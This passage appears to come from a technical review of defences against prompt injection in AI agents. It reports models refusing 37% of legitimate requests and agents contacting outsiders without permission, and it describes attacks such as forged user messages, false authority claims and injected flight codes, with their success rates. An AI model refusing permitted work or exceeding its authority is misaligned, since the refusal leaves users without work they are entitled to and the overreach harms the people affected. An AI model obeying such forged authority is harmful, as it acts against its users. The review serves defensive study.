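Labelling each piece of text with its source is a simple way to apply the authority test, but a label may not change how a model uses the text. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied agents that choose between two software packages. One publisher falsely claimed in its own package's description that the rival package was no longer maintained. In the main test, the agent chose that publisher's package in all 72 trials. When the researchers rewrote every description as a statement by its publisher, the agent repeated who had made the claim but still reasoned from it, and again chose the same package in all 72 trials.

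Louck and colleagues propose checking standing, which is a speaker's right to make claims about a subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not a competitor's. Software can check this by looking up who owns each package, without finding out whether the claim is true. When the check was used to decide which descriptions to act on, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that succeeded without it and interfered with none of 348 honest choices.

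However, the check misses invented criteria. A publisher who writes that a good package must have a certain feature has made no claim about any package on offer, so there is no owner to look up. A verifier has the same problem when an author writes that a patch is good enough once it passes the tests, so it needs a separate record of who may set criteria.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use such information when they have it. Each of its 135 scenario pairs presents the same request twice with one difference. For example, a memo asks the agent to email a client list, and the memo's author is a verified colleague in the first scenario and an unverified outsider in the second. The agent passes only if it acts in the first and refuses in the second, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

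| What ten models received | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
| No information about sources or permissions | 5.8% |
| Verified source labels and a list of permitted actions | 49% |
| The same, with every unauthorised action blocked | 63% |

The information made a large difference, but perfect blocking added only 14 points, because the models also failed 37% of the requests they should have carried out. When they gave a reason, they most often said that the material was sensitive. A verifier that behaved the same way would reject a patch even when the owner really had narrowed the task. Studies that test only attacks cannot detect this problem, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

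### The argument from contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that any fixed policy can get both cases right. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether information should flow from one person to another depends on the norms of the setting as well as the information itself. A doctor may send a patient's test result to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

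The norms depend on five things: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same list to an agent's actions. When an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it, the agent needs to know whether the head did approve it. Separating instructions from data does not settle this, because the claim of approval is data whether it is true or false.

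They argue that an attacker can give a false value for any of the five features, chosen so that the action would be proper if the value were true. An agent that cannot check such claims must either accept some false ones or reject some true ones. They add that even if the agent gets all five features right, an attacker can influence its judgement of what is proper, for instance by saying that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today. The claim may be true, in which case confirming the meeting could be right.

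They prove a limited version of this. Suppose an action is proper in one state of the world, w⁺, and improper in another, w⁻, where an attacker has made everything look the same. The agent observes the same thing, o, in both:

O(w⁺) = O(w⁻) = o

Let p be the probability that the agent acts when it observes o. Since it cannot tell the states apart, p is the same in both. Its chance of error is p in the attack state, where it should not act, and 1 − p in the legitimate state, where it should. Therefore:

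p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more, and an agent that always responds the same way to o will always be wrong in one of the states.

In the private-records example, the author might report that the owner has agreed to postpone the download link until next week. In w⁺ the owner did agree, and in w⁻ the author made up the agreement. A verifier that has only the report must approve the patch equally often in both.

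### What the proof assumes

The proof is sound, but it requires the two states to look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that they do not show that such a pair exists in every deployment, and that further verification can remove it. If the verifier can consult a record of the owner's decisions that the author cannot edit, w⁺ and w⁻ no longer look identical, so the theorem does not apply. The title's "may always" therefore also depends on the informal claim that attackers can invent new contexts faster than designers can add ways to check them.

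The theorem also does not account for how often such pairs arise or how much harm each error does. A verifier that withholds its verdict until the owner replies makes the error of blocking a legitimate patch, but this may delay the patch by only an hour, whereas approving the wrong patch could expose every record. The trade-off is most serious for a system that must decide alone and at once. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that consulting the user can resolve the ambiguity.

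The theorem also takes the norm as given, so it does not help when the owner and the author disagree in good faith about whether a partial repair is acceptable.

Their experiments show how easily current models accept false authority when they have no way to check it. An email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a request that did not authorise it to send anything. Unoptimised emails made it send a message in 0.67% of cases. An attacking model then revised the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour. It had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios, and succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. Most often it forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email thread. The same emails, unchanged, worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

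This is strong evidence against relying on the model's judgement, but weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable. The successful attacks exploited the assistant's inability to check the forged message. An assistant that could search the user's sent mail would have a way to check it.

Another experiment used pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One email falsely claimed that the user had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two injection detectors could barely tell the emails apart (AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59), as one would expect if authority is not visible in the text. But the false claim had little effect on the assistant. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that did not. Most of its errors came from ignoring the limits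 of the user's request.

Agents can also give a source more authority than it has when no attacker is involved. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email made one request that the agent was permitted to carry out and another, to contact an outsider, that it was not. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, zero and zero. A patch's author is entitled to describe the patch, but a code reviewer could make the same mistake by also letting the author redefine the reviewer's job.

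### Making authority explicit and checkable

The natural reply to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian is that a system need not infer authority from the conversation. The user or operator can record it somewhere that the attacker cannot write to. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) develops this with cryptography. A trusted service signs a grant, γ, which permits a set of effects, C(γ). Software outside the model checks the signature and allows an action only if its effect belongs to that set. The paper proves that, whatever the untrusted data contains:

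permitted effects ⊆ C(γ)

A document can contain text presented as a new grant, but that text has no effect without a valid signature. The model does not have to detect that the grant is false, because nothing written in the document carries authority.

If the owner signed every change to the task, the verifier could check whether the owner had really postponed the download link, and it would ignore any unsigned change. The scheme would fail if someone stole the owner's key or persuaded the owner to sign a bad change, but a claim in the author's report could not change the task.

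The guarantee rules out only actions that the grant does not permit. If a platform allows its agent to refund up to $2,000, a false refund of $1,074.99 is within the grant, and data can still affect the amount the agent chooses. A grant limited to the amount in the order record would block that refund. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that limiting authority solves only part of the problem if designers ignore how untrusted content influences decisions within those limits. Likewise, a signed task to protect the records would not settle whether 12 passing tests are enough.

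Telling an agent which sources to trust when they conflict can help, even if the statement is unsigned. Zhang and colleagues tested prompts that did this. A general ranking of system, user and tool output reduced attack success from 17.0% to 12.8%. A version that named the authoritative sources in each environment, such as platform policies over the parties' claims, reduced it to 8.9%, and agents still completed 99.3% of the tasks that contained no attack. Both results are better than those of ARGUS on this benchmark. But the researchers used the same principles to build the cases and write the prompts, and they caution that the results may overstate how well the prompts work elsewhere.

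### AuthGraph's rules about sources

In AuthGraph, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, a planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. Before the agent reads any outside content, the planner lists the tools the agent is likely to call and the sources that may supply each important value. This plan resembles a contract fixed in advance, but it can specify a value's source without specifying the value.

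Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. The planner requires the flight code to come from the flight search. An attacker puts a false flight code in a hotel listing. The agent may use the flight-booking tool, so a check that covers only tools would allow the booking. AuthGraph searches for the code in the flight results, does not find it, and blocks the booking.

The table shows attack success and the share of tasks completed without an attack, for agents running on GPT-4o.

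| Benchmark | Attack success, without → with AuthGraph | Tasks completed, without → with AuthGraph |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% |
| AgentDyn | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% |

Without the check on where values came from, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 18%, so that check contributed a good deal.

Wang and colleagues' claim that an attacker has no channel through which to influence the plan holds only for the first plan. When a task depends on what the agent finds, the planner marks a step for replanning and then reads the outside content. Software still limits the new plan to a list of tools chosen earlier, but the attacker's text can influence the choices within that list.

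The researchers also exclude cases where the user told the agent to trust a source that an attacker has altered. For example, a user might ask the agent to invite Alice using the address in a file, when the file contains the attacker's address. They argue that the agent stayed within its authority because the user chose to trust the file. This is consistent with the authority test, which treats a false answer from the proper source as misinformation, but the invitation still goes to the wrong person. About 40% of the AgentDyn tasks they examined delegate trust in this way, although they removed only two of 60 samples as missed attacks for this reason.

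Zhang and colleagues did not test AuthGraph, so its performance on the refund case is unknown. If its plan required the amount to come from the order record, a search for $1,074.99 in that record would fail. A false rule is harder to catch, because the agent might correctly read $899.99 from the record and then add $175. When a search fails or a value requires reasoning, AuthGraph passes the value to a language model. Under the published prompt, that model must accept the value unless it can quote an injected instruction to use it from the authorised source's output, and it must not check the agent's arithmetic. Read literally, the prompt would let the inflated refund through, because the false policy is in the buyer's evidence, not the order record.

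### ARGUS and the limits of filling in details

Weng and colleagues designed ARGUS around the principle that outside content may fill in missing details but may not redefine the task. ARGUS first extracts from the user's request three conditions that every later action must respect. As the agent works, a language model divides each new document into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. For example, a passage that cites a compliance policy is anomalous unless the agent has found that policy in a source it had reason to consult.

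Before an action that changes anything, ARGUS traces each argument back to the passages that support it. If any of these passages is anomalous, it checks whether the benign ones alone would be enough. It also checks the action against the three conditions, and it blocks the action if either check fails.

The researchers tested ARGUS on 40 tasks, each with eight kinds of attack tailored to the task. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 28.8% to 3.8%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 92.5% to 87.5%. People who knew the design of ARGUS and could see how it had handled each attack then rewrote the attacks to defeat it, and 5.9% succeeded. But the success rate of attacks through messages from another agent rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. Each person submitted only one final version.

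Labelling the passages was the most important part. Without it, 25.0% of attacks succeeded, while replacing the three extracted conditions with the user's original request raised attack success only to 8.1%. The latter result does not show how many attacks would succeed with no check against the task.

ARGUS did less well on the Amazon benchmark, where it cut attack success from 17.0% to 9.8% but also lowered task completion from 95.3% to 78.9%. The models, tasks and implementation all differed, so no single cause explains the gap. One likely weakness is that a model has to read the attacker's text to decide whether it is benign. *APEX* (2026) makes this criticism of several defences that reconstruct authority from an agent's run, because the attacker has already added text to the material they use to set the standard. In the refund case, the labelling model has little reason to suspect a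 plain statement of the authorised total unless it compares the statement with the order record.

The principle behind ARGUS suits verifiers well, but applying it depends on recognising when a detail redefines the task. If the owner asked only for protected records, "protected once the 12 tests pass" can look like a missing detail supplied by the report's author. Neither the label on the report nor a signature on the owner's request settles whether it is a detail or a redefinition, so the verifier has to ask the owner or apply a standard the owner has already approved.
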